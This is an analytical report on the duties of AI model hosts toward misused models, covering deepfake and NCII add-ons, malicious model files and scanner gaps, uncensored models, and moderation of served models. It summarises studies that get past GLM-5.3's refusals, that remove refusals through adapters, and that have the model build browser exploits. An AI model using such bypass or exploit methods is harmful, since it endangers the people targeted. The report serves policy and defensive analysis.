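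Civitai scans the filenames, tags and sample images of uploaded models for signs of minors. But it had not begun testing what new models could generate before offering them, had no system for testing models already on the site, and had not added a child-safety section to model pages. Thorn had identified all three gaps in July 2024. Civitai blamed a lack of automated testing tools and computing hardware, and hoped to launch a trial system later in 2025.

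The numbers should be treated with some caution because the companies supplied them and Thorn did not verify them. Thorn's summary of the earlier reports recorded that Civitai had blocked more than 400 uploads by October 2024, yet the later total was only 380. Thorn's *Safety by Design* (2025), a review of the first year, concluded that model hubs still did not consistently evaluate uploads and called hosting an "untapped" chokepoint. Thorn sells detection software and advice, so it has some financial interest in more checking, but Civitai's own account supports the conclusion.

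### Checking models without watching people

A host can look for abusive models without collecting information about the people who use them. It can read a model's public page, compare its hash with those of known abusive files or send it test requests. In August 2026 Bouchaud and Semenzin built a prototype that automatically tests Spaces and picks out those that can produce NCII. It examines what an app can do, so it doesn't need to read visitors' requests.

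A host checks people when it reads their requests, keeps logs or identifies them. Examples include Chau and He's record of each customer's requests and outputs, and Civitai's request filter, which considers a user's earlier prompts when judging intent. By January 2025, that filter had flagged 0.027% of requests (Portnoff, 2025, *Safety by Design Three-Month Progress Report*), or about one in every 3,700 it examined. Surveillance is a serious objection to this kind of check.

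A host can adopt one kind of check without the other. Thorn and its co-authors ask hosts of other people's models to assess those models, but recommend checking requests and outputs only to developers and companies that serve their own models. Checks on public uploads are less intrusive than checks on private ones, because the uploader has already chosen to show the file to everyone.

The distinction is harder to maintain when a general-purpose model fails a test. If a host removed every image editor that could undress someone in a photo, it would also take useful tools away from people who edit pictures of products. The host could instead change the model, as Civitai does for some models it serves, using small add-ons called semi-permeable membranes that suppress particular concepts. Or the host could filter the outputs, which would mean scanning every visitor's pictures, though the software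 wouldn't have to record who asked for them.

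## The case for dividing duties by control

On the third view, each party should do what its information and powers allow. A developer should test a model before release because it has the training data and the people who built the model. An app's author should filter outputs because the author decides what the app shows. A host should do a good deal more for models it runs than for files it only stores, where its duties are little more than reading the files' pages and answering reports. Hugging Face would therefore have greater duties for a Space that runs the Qwen editor than for the editor's download page.

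People who hold this view agree with defenders of notice and action that a repository can't supervise what happens to downloaded files. They also agree with advocates of checking that a host shouldn't wait for a complaint about something it can already see.

### How published guidance divides the work

Srikumar and colleagues give the most detailed division. They list 15 measures for reducing the risks of open models and name at least one primary actor for each, sometimes with a secondary actor in support. Developers are primary actors for 12 of the measures. Hosts are primary actors for five: moderating the models they carry, running incident-reporting channels, penalising users who break the rules, deciding when to stop offering a model, and publishing transparency reports. Hosts share all of these except moderation with at least one other party.

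Ten of the 15 measures are meant to prevent misuse, two to detect it and three to respond to it. Hosts lead on all three responses but on only one of the ten preventive measures, moderation, so in practice this division is closer to notice and action than it first appears. Moderation is a broad task, however, and Srikumar and colleagues suggest that a host could review a model's documentation, guidance for users and evidence of testing, in some cases before upload. They caution that reviewing before upload is poorly suited to constantly revised software and could turn a neutral platform into a publisher.

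They separate storing from serving most clearly when they discuss monitoring. A host that runs models "should directly monitor the usage of hosted models" and enforce its terms. For downloaded models, they ask the host to follow up reports of abuse and make harmful models harder to find. Penalties can include a warning, a suspension, a demand to change the project, a lower search ranking or, in severe cases, a report to the authorities. Partnership on AI's *Guidance for Safe Foundation Model Deployment* (2023) originally addressed developers. After public comments, the organisation expanded it to cover adapters, hosts and app developers, using the same list of measures.

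Barrett, Newman and colleagues (2025) give a more general rule in *AI Risk-Management Standards Profile for General-Purpose AI (GPAI) and Foundation Models*, a set of voluntary practices from the University of California, Berkeley. An organisation should take on a task if it has "access to information, capability, or opportunity to develop capability" that is either enough to act constructively or substantially greater than what others in the chain have. A host that can see an app's traffic meets the first condition even if the app's author can see it too. A host that can see only part of the traffic might meet the second if nobody else can see any.

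Barrett and colleagues apply the rule to developers and to companies that build or deploy applications, but don't name hosts. They also advise anyone who substantially retrains a model to consider the developer's duties for that change, because the new version may have abilities that the original lacked. Extending the rule to a host that serves models is easy to justify, since serving a model to the public is close to deploying it, but the case for extending it to an archive is less obvious.

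NIST's *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (2025) briefly addresses hosts. NIST, the US standards agency, wrote it mainly for developers but added a section on eight other groups. NIST suggests that hosting platforms can adopt terms of service that reduce misuse and set up systems to monitor and report evidence of it. Cloud companies that rent out computing power can protect model weights from theft. App stores and similar platforms can add safeguards to models that people use directly. A host that serves models seems to belong to both the first and last of these groups, but NIST doesn't say so.

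Some of NIST's advice to developers would also help hosts. NIST says developers that publish weights should find out how people misuse them and work with hosting platforms to counter versions intended for misuse. For monitoring, it suggests cheap automated scans followed by human review of what they flag, partly to protect users' privacy.

NIST's *Updated Guidelines for Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* has no legal force and, as far as the public record shows, was still a draft in December 2026. NIST released this second draft on January 15, 2025, and invited comments until March 15. Five days after the release, President Trump revoked an executive order on which the draft partly rested.

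All of this guidance treats the developer as the party that determines what a model can do. Goemans, Altman and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, argue that this is becoming less true. People can make a finished model more capable by giving it more computing time for each answer, surrounding it with tools, or combining it with restricted assets such as classified data. Google's Big Sleep, for example, connected a language model to a code browser and a debugger, and the combined system found a previously unknown software flaw. Goemans and colleagues argue that when a system is significantly more capable than its base model, its provider is "best placed to take at least some responsibility" for the risk. Most apps aren't that much more capable than their base models, and Goemans and colleagues admit that it will be hard to find the few that are.

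By this reasoning, a host that offers a model with a debugger and a long-running agent takes on duties that a host returning plain answers does not. Extra computing time is a harder case, because a customer who used it on rented processors would add the capability, but the host would sell the computing that made it possible. Goemans and colleagues cite a small Qwen model that matched larger reasoning models, such as a version of OpenAI's o3-mini, when researchers used more computing on each question. Nine of the paper's eleven authors work at Google DeepMind, and a developer benefits when others share responsibility for its models. However, Google also runs a cloud service that would have to take on some of that responsibility.

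### Marketplaces as an access point

Gorwa and Veale want model marketplaces to become a "careful, fair, and proportionate regulatory access point". An access point lets public authorities influence many people they couldn't deal with one by one. A regulator can't supervise hundreds of thousands of uploaders, but a marketplace already decides how visible each model is and how easily a visitor can run it.

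The qualifying words matter because other people can use the same access point. Copyright holders and government security bodies also have reasons to want particular models removed. Gorwa and Veale found that marketplaces were already under pressure to remove some, and in 2024 the marketplaces were responding with little legal guidance. The argument concerns who can act effectively. It doesn't establish that a marketplace is to blame for a model or should pay for the harm.

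Among other practices, Gorwa and Veale examine how marketplaces have relied on licences. A developer can attach terms that forbid certain uses, as Hugging Face and the research project BigScience did for their language model BLOOM. If somebody publishes a version that breaks the terms, the marketplace can cite the licence when removing it and needs no rule of its own. Gorwa and Veale call this creative but potentially unsustainable. Srikumar and colleagues point out that usually only the rights holder or its agent can enforce a licence, that the terms may be vague, and that users may move to a model with fewer restrictions. Qwen's image editor has an Apache licence that doesn't restrict what people use it for, so a host relying on licences would have no grounds to remove an undressing add-on made for it. Srikumar and colleagues suggest that hosts list the licences they consider clear enough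 to act on.

Marketplaces also restrict access, for instance by gating a model or switching off its demo. This deters casual users, but gating has no effect on copies already downloaded. Account penalties depend on people logging in, so they work better against uploaders than downloaders, as Srikumar and colleagues point out.

Automated moderation can cover far more material than a small staff can. But Gorwa and Veale consider many of the safety systems that marketplaces encourage people to add "quite flawed". They also note that a capable user can do harm with an ordinary general-purpose model. A scan for harmful tuning would miss such a model because nobody has tuned it for abuse.

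The remaining practice is to make policy openly by discussing rules and difficult cases with users. Hugging Face did this with little preparation in its 2022 discussion of the 4chan model.

### The 4chan model as a test case

Kilcher, a YouTuber, adapted and published the model. He also ran the bot, which he called a prank and eventually shut off himself. EleutherAI had supplied the base model and other researchers had supplied the dataset, but neither could stop Kilcher from combining them. Hugging Face controlled the model's page and the demo on it.

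People soon used the model's discussion page to report what the demo produced. A graduate student described giving the demo harmless tweets four times. One reply was a single word, a racial slur, and in another the model turned a sentence about climate change into a conspiracy theory about Jews. Several prominent researchers condemned the whole experiment, arguing that it was unethical to make the bot interact with 4chan's users.

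Delangue, the chief executive, called the experiments "pretty bad and inappropriate" on the same page where he offered to keep the files up without the demo. Gorwa and Veale recount that Hugging Face had no content policy for such a case and nothing like a social media company's moderation department. Delangue wrote that the company was still working on its ethical review process. When staff blocked the model after all, one anonymous user objected that "a model is a tool".

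Delangue's offer fits the third view fairly well. The demo ran on Hugging Face's machines, so the company was directly responsible for it, while Kilcher was responsible for the bot. Whether to remove the files was harder to decide, because researchers might have used them to study or detect toxic speech. The public discussion gave Hugging Face a useful, free test of the model within days. But it couldn't replace a rule written in advance, and it mostly reached people who already used the site, so a 4chan user who had unknowingly argued with the bot was unlikely to take part.

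### What each kind of host would owe

None of these authors sets out separate duties for a host that only stores models, one that serves other people's models, and one that serves a model under contract with its developer. The table applies their shared principle to all three. The resulting duties may differ from a host's legal duties.

| Duty | Only stores models | Serves others' models | Serves under contract with the developer |
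|---|---|---|---|
| Policy | Publish rules on what people may upload | Also publish rules on what users may ask a model to do | Also agree whose rules apply when the host's and developer's differ |
| Intake checks | Read the model's page and compare the file with known abusive ones; ask for fuller documentation of riskier types | Also test the model before offering it | Also obtain the developer's test results for the version on offer |
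| Gating | Give uploaders a way to gate models, and require it for some risky ones | Also require an account for risky functions | Verify business customers and make them responsible for controlling their own users |
| Moderation | Moderate pages, names and sample outputs | Also check requests and outputs, or confirm that the app's author does | Also agree who sets the filters and who may relax them |
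| Logging | Record uploads, complaints, removals and reasons | Also keep limited records of flagged requests | Also agree what the developer may see |
| Incident response | Answer reports and inform the uploader and developer | Also pause the model or app during an investigation | Also agree how quickly host and developer must warn each other |
| Removal | Take down the page and known copies on the site | Stop running the model, then decide separately about the files | Withdraw the model or return to an earlier version, and notify customers |

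A company that both stores and serves models has one set of duties for the models it stores and another for those it serves. Hugging Face, for instance, would have to test an image editor before running it for visitors, but wouldn't have to test every file in its archive.

Contracts let a host require things that a public repository can hardly require of strangers, such as test results or a named contact who can be reached at night. They can also limit what one side knows. On Amazon Bedrock, the model's developer doesn't see prompts or answers by default, so Amazon would have to notice misuse itself or agree to share what it finds.

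Users would probably resist the logging duty most. Srikumar and colleagues compare the problem to the dispute over end-to-end encryption, which prevents a messaging company from reading its users' messages. They note that studies of encrypted services found ways to reduce abuse that didn't always require access to what users wrote. The logging duty in the table therefore covers only limited records of flagged requests. A host can learn a good deal from complaints, account histories and its own tests without keeping every prompt.

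### When a shared duty becomes nobody's duty

Suppose a Space lets visitors undress people in photographs. The model's developer can say it released a general-purpose editor, and the adapter's creator can say an add-on does nothing until somebody loads it into an app. The Space's author may be anonymous, and the host can say the author should have added a filter.

The division that Srikumar and colleagues propose doesn't fully resolve this. They assign filters for a particular use to adapters and app developers, and don't list hosts even as secondary actors. But AI Forensics found that few developers of popular Spaces supply such a filter, and the proposal doesn't assign anyone to step in when they don't. It does list hosts as secondary actors for monitoring, which might reveal the abuse after it had begun.

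Some duties can be shared without a problem. If a developer, a host and an app's author all accept complaints, a victim has three places to go and needs only one of them to respond. Sharing is riskier for a task that needs doing only once, such as testing a model or adding a filter, because each party can assume that another has done it. Only four of the 15 measures have a single responsible party and no secondary actor.

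Government guidance hasn't settled the matter either. In May 2026, more than 400 people attended a NIST workshop on handling incidents involving what the agency calls "super intelligence", including misuse and malfunctions. NIST's November bulletin, *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026), still listed clarifying the responsibilities of developers, deployers and users as future work, and did not mention hosts separately. Goemans and colleagues warn that rules aimed at individual organisations work poorly for open-weights models, where responsibility is fragmented.

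Basing duties on information also lets a host reduce them by choosing to know little. It can decline to test models, delete its records early or pass requests on to another company. A careful host that runs tests would then acquire duties that a careless competitor avoids.

Barrett and colleagues partly close this gap by counting an organisation's "opportunity to develop capability" and what it "reasonably" believes it might be able to do. Civitai explained that it lacked the tools and hardware to test new models. Under this rule, it would also have had to ask whether it could get them. The rule needs some limit, because a rich company could develop almost any capability if it spent enough. One possible limit is to require a capability only if it would prevent enough harm to justify its cost.

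A host may also have a good reason not to know what its users request. Deleting prompts protects the privacy of people who did nothing wrong, and a company shouldn't have to collect everyone's requests just to prove that it isn't deliberately ignoring them. But privacy is no reason to leave a model's public page unread, such as one advertising nude pictures of a named actress, because anyone can read it.

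### Putting the division in writing

The simplest fix is to write down who does what. Barrett and colleagues want organisations to document roles, lines of communication, and which safeguards they considered and why they chose or rejected them. A host that decided against testing image editors would then have a record of that decision and couldn't later present it as an oversight. They also repeat a useful question from an earlier NIST guide: who receives concerns about a system, and does that person have the authority to limit or stop its use?

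One proposal is for separate teams within a company to check one another's work. Researchers are the first line of defence, staff responsible for risk, law and security are the second, and internal auditors are the third. The first team reports to the chief executive, and the other two to the board or its committees. This would suit Amazon or Microsoft better than a volunteer archive, which might manage with one named person and a deputy.

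Companies can divide these duties by contract. A public repository doesn't negotiate a contract with each uploader, but it could use its upload form to ask who will handle each duty. The author of a Space might have to state whether the app filters its outputs, who reads complaints and how quickly they respond. Thorn's proposed child-safety section for model pages applies a similar idea to one kind of abuse.

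Written promises are of little use when whoever made them ignores them or disappears. The division also needs a default duty-holder, who must act when the party originally responsible doesn't. The secondary actors that Srikumar and colleagues name are a weak version of this, since they need only "consider, adapt, or support" a measure. Barrett and colleagues' second condition is stronger because it points to whoever has substantially more information or capability than the others.

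When an app runs on a host's machines and its author is no longer involved, the host is usually the party with control. It can see the requests, add a check or stop the app, and a complainant can find it. If the uploader of a stored model has vanished, the host can still read the model's page and take it down. Only the user controls a copy on their own computer, and no default rule changes that.

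Duties are easiest to assign when one company works at several layers. Srikumar and colleagues observe that such a company may be responsible for the duties at each one. When Amazon offers its own model on Bedrock, for example, it can't refer a complaint about the model's training to a separate developer.

A default duty could lead authors to skip their own filters and leave the host to pay for them. A host can prevent this by making a working filter a condition of using its processors and by switching off apps that fail a test. The author would still do most of the work, and the host would only have to check that the filter works. The host would not need to check every translation tool or chess program, but it would need a reliable way to tell which apps and models need checking.

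## Can a host recognise a harmful model?

A host can check a model for malicious code in its files, an abusive purpose stated on its page, and dangerous abilities that nobody has declared. Malicious code is the easiest to find because software can scan for it automatically, though scanners make mistakes. Stated purposes take more judgement, and uploaders can reword a page to hide them. Undeclared abilities are the hardest to find because somebody has to run the model to test for them, which can take weeks and is sometimes illegal.

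### Malicious code in model files

A model file can harm the computer that loads it. Programmers share models as files, and some file formats can hold commands as well as numbers. The best known of these formats is pickle, which comes with the Python programming language. Loading a pickle file can run any command its maker put inside, even if the model itself works normally. The victim is usually the person who downloaded the model, so a host that wants to keep its users has a commercial reason to check files for harmful commands.

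Hugging Face uses four scanners. ClamAV is a general antivirus program, and picklescan, Hugging Face's own tool, lists suspicious code that a pickle file would call. Scanners from two outside companies, Protect AI and JFrog, look for threats specific to models. The site shows the most severe label from any of the four. *On the (In)Security of Loading Machine Learning Models* (Digregorio, Di Gennaro and colleagues, 2025) compared five popular model hubs and found documented scanning only at Hugging Face.

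Protect AI had scanned 4.47 million model versions in 1.41 million repositories by April 1, 2025, according to its *4M Models Scanned*. It reported 352,000 unsafe or suspicious issues in 51,700 models, or roughly one model for every 27 repositories. Most of these issues were probably not attacks, since a "suspicious" file may just use a feature that attackers also use. Digregorio and colleagues cite earlier researchers who monitored Hugging Face for three months and found 91 malicious models.

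Scanners also differ in which models they flag. In an earlier scan of more than 400,000 models, Protect AI found 3,354 that could run arbitrary code, and Hugging Face's own scans had not marked 1,347 of them as unsafe. A file that can run code isn't necessarily malicious, and Protect AI had some interest in showing this gap because it sells scanning software.

Digregorio and colleagues independently tested Hugging Face's scanners using six security flaws they had found in Keras, which people use to build models, and Skops, which people use to save them. With Hugging Face's permission, they uploaded a working attack for each flaw several weeks after the flaws became public. Hugging Face labelled three of the files "Unsafe" and two "Safe". The sixth never got a final label because it stayed in one scanner's queue. Hugging Face also labelled two harmless models "Unsafe" because they contained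 a type of component that attackers sometimes misuse. Six attacks are too few to estimate how often the scanners fail, and Hugging Face may have improved them since.

Both attacks labelled "Safe" were in the Skops format, which Hugging Face introduced in 2022 as a more secure way to save models. None of the four scanners supported the format, so they couldn't check the files properly and found nothing. The site showed this as a clean result, when a label such as "not checked" would have been more accurate. This matters because people rely on these checks. Digregorio and colleagues surveyed 53 people who had loaded or shared models, and 39 said they would feel more comfortable loading a model from a hub with security scanners.

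Some malicious models are hard to detect. *PickleBall* (2025) shows that a scanner working from a list of known dangerous functions can miss an attack that uses a function not on the list. A host could instead accept only files that hold plain numbers, but users would then need to get the code that runs the model from somewhere else, and that code could be malicious too.

False alarms are common, so hosts have reason not to delete every flagged file. *Some Models Pose Security Risk* reports that Hugging Face usually flags a suspect model and leaves it up for users to download at their own risk. Anyone who thinks a finding is wrong can dispute it in the public database of scan results, according to Palo Alto Networks' *Reporting New Threats*.

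None of these scanners checks what a model will produce. An add-on trained to make nude pictures of a particular actress contains no malicious code, so it could pass all four scans and get the label "Safe".

### Models whose pages state a purpose

Many abusive models are easy to find because their makers want users to find them. In *Deepfakes on Demand*, Hawkins, Russell and Mittelstadt (2025) counted the models that anyone could download to make deepfakes (realistic generated pictures of identifiable people). For ethical reasons, they generated no pictures and relied on the models' metadata (names, descriptions, tags and download counts).

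Hawkins and colleagues began with Civitai, where uploaders can tag a model "Celebrity". An initial check suggested that almost all models with this tag were meant to produce realistic pictures of real people, usually someone named in the model's title. The researchers collected all 34,439 models with the tag, which users had downloaded 14.9 million times since November 2022. About 80% were LoRA add-ons. Some depicted people who were not widely known, including one with fewer than 10,000 Instagram followers.

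They then examined a smaller group of models by hand on both Civitai and Hugging Face. They searched for image models with "Stable Diffusion", "SD" or "Flux" in their names, removed copies and rarely used models, and read the names and descriptions of the remaining 15,349. About 2,080 were deepfake models, and 96% of those targeted women. In the wider Civitai collection, 97 of the 100 most downloaded celebrity models depicted individual women, one depicted a man and two depicted mixed groups.

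Civitai had 1,884 of the hand-checked deepfake models and Hugging Face had 197. These figures may understate Hugging Face's share, because it published only monthly downloads and Hawkins and colleagues had to use a different cut-off there. The count also dates from December 2024, before much of Civitai's banned material moved to Hugging Face.

Not all deepfake models are meant for sexual images, and metadata doesn't reliably identify the ones that are. Of the 34,439 celebrity models, 4,998 were tagged "sexy", but only 77 were tagged "nude" and 46 "nsfw", a common warning for sexual content. In the hand-checked group, about one deepfake model in eight had a name that suggested sexual use, usually the name of someone who appeared in adult films. Hawkins and colleagues suspect that uploaders use vaguer names to stay within the sites' rules. If so, stricter enforcement would make these labels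 less informative.

Still, one search on a public tag found most of these models, so Civitai could have found them too. Its rules at the time banned sexual pictures of real people but didn't clearly ban models that could make them. Hugging Face's policy required the consent of the people shown, yet Hawkins and colleagues found no mention of consent on any of the pages they read. A host can't tell from a page whether somebody agreed privately, but it could require evidence of consent before accepting a model of a real person, as Hawkins and colleagues suggest.

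A host can also look for harmful models by checking uploaders' accounts. The celebrity models came from 2,804 people, one of whom had uploaded 975, so reviewing that account would have covered nearly 3% of the collection. But about half of the uploaders had shared only one such model, so account checks would miss many people.

### Uncensored models and ambiguous labels

Labels are harder to interpret when a model has no single target. Stokel-Walker reported more than 6,500 uncensored models on Hugging Face, about 0.2% of the site's total. A search can find these as easily as it finds celebrity models, but the label only describes how somebody altered the model. It doesn't show that the person designed it for attacks, which Hugging Face's policy forbids.

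In October, Hugging Face removed one model marketed for cyberattacks but left similar ones up. The uploader still offered another altered version of the same base model. Its title didn't mention attacks, and users had to accept conditions before downloading it, but its page advertised that it refused just 7.5% of harmful requests.

Hugging Face may have judged the models by their titles, in which case an uploader could keep an equally capable model on the site by choosing a milder name. Or it may have acted only on the one model that somebody reported. Either way, the host needed a clearer rule about which models to remove, since it could find the remaining models that advertised attacks without better detection.

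A rule for recognising harmful models is difficult to write. Arditi, whose research helped make it possible to remove a model's refusals, told Stokel-Walker of feeling "a bit torn" about uncensored models. A host could investigate further if a model doesn't refuse harmful requests, and act if the model is advertised for use in attacks. It would still need to know what the model can do, because an uncensored model that writes poor code is much less dangerous than one that can break into a browser.

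### Abilities that nobody declares

Reading a model's weights doesn't reveal whether it can write a working cyberattack. A tester has to give the model tasks and see how far it gets. AISI has tracked models' cyber abilities this way since 2023. Such tests are much slower than scanning a file, and they can miss abilities if the testers choose the wrong tasks or give the model too little time.

Axios reported that Z.ai had warned about GLM-5.3's ability to find security flaws and had trained the model to find them by letting it practise in controlled environments. A host could therefore have known that the model deserved attention, but it couldn't have known from the announcement how often the model would succeed or how well its refusals would withstand attempts to bypass them.

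*GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) reports Anthropic's tests of GLM-5.3 and Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had released only to selected defenders because of its cyber abilities. *Open weights, no brakes* (Vonk, 2026) sets out the main results. On a test of building complete attacks from known flaws in Chrome's JavaScript engine, GLM-5.3 succeeded in 50 of 410 attempts and Mythos Preview in 56. On 100 tasks that required taking full control of other programs, GLM-5.3 succeeded in 4% and Mythos Preview in 6%. GLM-5.3's predecessor, GLM-5.2, had scored zero.

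Even low percentages like these matter, because an attacker can try repeatedly and needs only one attempt to work. In a separate session, a researcher had GLM-5.3 look for flaws in a popular browser for a day and spent less than an hour supervising it. The model found several unknown flaws and combined them into a web page that could read files on a visitor's computer. Anthropic reported the flaws to the browser's maintainer. A smaller version of the model turned a known Chrome flaw into a working attack in eight hours for $20.40.

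Fasano and colleagues also tried to get past GLM-5.3's refusals in simulated settings. They succeeded between 64% and 100% of the time, depending on the technique, but their attacks failed against Claude models with safeguards. This is partly because, as Vonk notes, two of the three techniques need a degree of control over the model that Anthropic doesn't give its customers. A host that tests the released version's refusals therefore learns little about what a downloader could get from the model.

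The US testing centre CAISI reached a similar but less alarming conclusion. It called GLM-5.3 the most cyber-capable open-weights model yet released, but about four months behind the best US models. On the same test of Chrome attacks, GLM-5.3 scored 61.1% in CAISI's evaluation, and the best US model scored 100%. Anthropic's figure for GLM-5.3 was 12%. The scores differ so much because CAISI took the best of three attempts at each task and gave credit for partial progress, while Anthropic counted only complete attacks. A host that wanted to restrict models above a certain score would first have to choose a scoring method.

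Vonk also points out that Anthropic sells closed models and competes with Z.ai, so it benefits when open models look dangerous. CAISI's ranking is broadly similar, so Anthropic is unlikely to have invented the problem. Fasano and colleagues acknowledge that the same abilities can help defenders, so a host must still decide what to do even after a reliable test.

Time is a further obstacle. CAISI finished assessing GLM-5.2 on July 8, 2026, 22 days after its release. It published its results for GLM-5.3 on September 17, nearly three weeks after the weights were due, and Anthropic published its own on September 29. Altered versions had appeared within days. Hugging Face grew by about 2,400 models a day on average between August 2023 and September 2026, too many for anyone to give each a three-week assessment.

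Many uploads are modified copies of a few large models, so a host doesn't need to test every one. For example, it could use CAISI's public results for GLM-5.3 and assume that any version of that model has similar abilities until somebody shows otherwise. Hugging Face pages often list the base model, so these versions are easy to group. This shortcut fails when an uploader hides the base model or when further training adds new abilities. It would still let the host focus its limited testing time on new large models and on modified ones whose makers claim unusual abilities.

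### False alarms among three million models

Even an accurate check produces many false alarms when abusive models are rare. Suppose that 6,000 of a host's 3 million models were built for abuse. An automatic check catches 90% of them and wrongly flags 1% of the other 2,994,000. These rates are assumptions, and the result follows from simple arithmetic:

- The check correctly flags 90% of 6,000, or 5,400 models.
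- It wrongly flags 1% of 2,994,000, or 29,940 models.
- It flags 35,340 in all, so about 15% of its flags are right (5,400 divided by 35,340).
- It misses 600 abusive models.

If the host removed everything the check flagged, more than five in six removals would be mistakes. Having people review each flag for ten minutes would take about 5,900 hours, or more than three years of full-time work for one person. Catching every abusive model would raise the share of correct flags only to 17%, while cutting the false-alarm rate from 1% to 0.1% would raise it to 64%.

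The host could start by checking only its 30,000 most downloaded models, which are 1% of the total. If abusive models are as common there as elsewhere, the group would contain 60 of them. The check would flag 54 of these correctly and about 299 other models wrongly, and reviewing the 353 flags would take around 59 hours. The share of correct flags would still be 15%, but each correct flag would affect more users.

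Figures from Civitai give some idea of how many downloads the most popular models attract. The 100 most popular celebrity models made up 0.3% of the models that Hawkins and colleagues found but accounted for about 1.43 million downloads, nearly 10% of the total. If the 60 most popular abusive models in the example drew a fifth of all abusive downloads, the check would reach about 18% of those downloads with 1% of the reviewing work.

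Choosing a type of model where abuse is common also makes the flags more reliable. The table applies the same assumed error rates to two of the groups that Hawkins and colleagues checked by hand, and treats deepfake models as the ones to find.

| Models checked | Total | Models to find | Correct flags | False alarms | Share of flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole site (assumed) | 3,000,000 | 6,000 | 5,400 | 29,940 | 15% |
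| Most downloaded 1% (assumed) | 30,000 | 60 | 54 | 299 | 15% |
| Flux add-ons on Civitai | 3,072 | 1,085 | 977 | 20 | 98% |
| Stable Diffusion models on Hugging Face | 3,872 | 11 | 10 | 39 | 20% |

The same check is therefore almost always right about one group and usually wrong about another. Real error rates would also differ between groups, since a tool that recognises celebrity add-ons may be useless for finding cyberattack models.

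Popularity is also a poor guide to how harmful a model is. An add-on made to humiliate one schoolgirl might have five downloads, all by her classmates, and never reach the top 30,000. New uploads start with no downloads. A host would do better to check risky types of model when they are uploaded, check others as they become popular, and handle reports about private individuals or children before doing either. A host that runs a model itself can also check requests and outputs.

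### Tests a host may not be allowed to run

Measuring a check's error rates requires comparing its flags with what the models can do. For child sexual abuse material, that comparison may be illegal, because a tester who gets a model to produce such an image has helped make it. In England and Wales, the Protection of Children Act 1978 makes it an offence to make an indecent photograph of a child, including a computer-made image that looks like a photograph. US federal law also covers computer-generated images that are indistinguishable from real ones.

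A good motive doesn't automatically protect the tester. The British law has narrow exceptions, including one for investigating crime, but a company can't safely assume they cover routine checks on uploaded models. Keeping an image as evidence, or showing it to a colleague, could be a further offence.

Thorn's suggested classifier spares staff from seeing abuse images, but the model may still have produced them, so some legal risk probably remains. Thorn's separate tests for adult sexual content and for realistic pictures of children are safer. However, a general image model might well be able to produce both even if nobody built it for abuse, so this method is likely to produce false alarms. A host that can't lawfully test for abuse images directly has no easy way to find out how many of the alarms are false.

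Metadata is of limited use for recognising harmful models. Hawkins and colleagues found no models designed to produce realistic pictures of minors, but they caution that people usually share such material in more restricted settings. A host can search for suspicious names and compare files with known abusive models, as Civitai does, but neither method will reliably find a new file with an innocent name.

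The UK government could authorise direct testing under its November 2025 measures, which would be one way around the problem. An authorised tester could examine a popular image model before a host offers it, so the host's staff wouldn't have to take the legal risk. The tester could also measure how well Thorn's indirect tests predict the results of direct ones and publish the error rates for other hosts to use. But British authorisation wouldn't protect anyone from prosecution under another country's law, so Hugging Face couldn't rely on it to run the same tests in New York.

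## What a host can prevent when it runs the model

When a host runs a model itself, it can judge each request instead of guessing what somebody might do with a file.

### One request, step by step

Suppose a user uploads a photograph of a colleague and asks an image editor to remove her clothes. The host can act at seven points, from before the model runs to after the user receives the edited image.

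A host can begin by checking the user's account. This keeps out people the host has already banned and lets it set lower limits for new users, but doesn't catch a first offence. A login check adds almost no delay. Asking for a payment card or proof of identity deters more abuse, but the host then has to protect that information, and people with good reasons to stay anonymous may leave.

The next safeguard is input moderation, in which a classifier scores the instruction and the photograph before the model runs, usually in well under a second. Blocking a request at this stage saves the processor time needed to generate a picture. But the classifier can miss slang, or a harmless-looking instruction sent to an editor that already has an undressing add-on loaded. It also interferes with some legitimate work. AWS gives the examples of police analysts reviewing threats and health workers processing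 notes from a crisis, whose text can trigger the same safety mechanisms as an abuser's.

A model's training may make it refuse a request when it runs. Stan (2026) reports in *Hugging Face hosts the AI that undresses people, report finds* that Google's Gemini and OpenAI's ChatGPT refuse this kind of request. These refusals require almost nothing from the host, but the host has to rely on the developer's choices, and an adapter may have removed the refusals.

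Output moderation checks the finished picture, so it can catch abuse that the instruction didn't reveal. But by then the host has already paid to generate the picture, and the user has to wait for another check. The delay is more noticeable with text, because a chatbot normally shows its answer bit by bit. The host must either check the whole answer before showing it or accept that the user may read part of a harmful one.

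Logging helps the host find a user who splits abuse across many requests that each look innocent, but it doesn't stop the model from generating an abusive picture. Storage is cheap, but most of the records concern people who did nothing wrong, so it matters who may read them.

A person or another model can then review flagged requests and correct some of the classifier's mistakes. Human review is slow and expensive, and the user often has the generated image long before anyone checks the request.

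Finally, the host can suspend the user. This prevents later requests, but a mistaken suspension harms the user far more than one wrongful refusal would. In May 2026 a developer with free start-up credits complained on Microsoft's support forum that they had been unable to deploy any model for several days after a single run set off an alarm. The developer didn't want to pay for a support request. A forum moderator for Microsoft confirmed that the company's abuse detection had temporarily blocked the developer's AI service.

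### What AI Forensics found on Hugging Face

Few Spaces on Hugging Face use the moderation steps, according to AI Forensics' July 2026 study. Bouchaud and Semenzin reviewed the code of popular Spaces, tested the models behind leading image editors, and then recorded what visitors asked for.

For the code review, they collected the most-liked Spaces on June 25, up to 100 for each of 14 kinds of generative task. They then used GLM-5.2 to check the code of the Spaces that produce images or video for moderation. The review covered nearly 500 Spaces, according to Senator Hassan's letter for the Joint Economic Committee. Only 3%, or about 15, had output moderation in their code, and none had input moderation.

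The few Spaces that checked their images mostly used a tool that comes with the image model Stable Diffusion. The tool flags sexually explicit images, and the Space then shows an error message instead. Authors can add it with a few lines of code, so difficulty alone probably doesn't explain why so few Spaces have a filter.

A language model can misread code, and a Space may send its requests to an outside service whose filters don't show up in the Space's own files. The sample also included many kinds of image and video apps, some of which may have been unable to undress anyone. The 3% figure is therefore a reasonable guide to how rarely authors add filters, but it doesn't mean the other 97% of Spaces are dangerous.

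The lack of filters would matter less if the models themselves refused requests to undress someone, but seven of the nine models behind the top-ranked image editors complied. Bouchaud and Semenzin gave each model an AI-generated picture of a woman and one instruction to undress her, without trying to trick it.

The test shows that a visitor needed no technical skill. Nine models are too few to estimate a rate for the whole site, and a single instruction isn't enough to tell how easily somebody could get around the two refusals.

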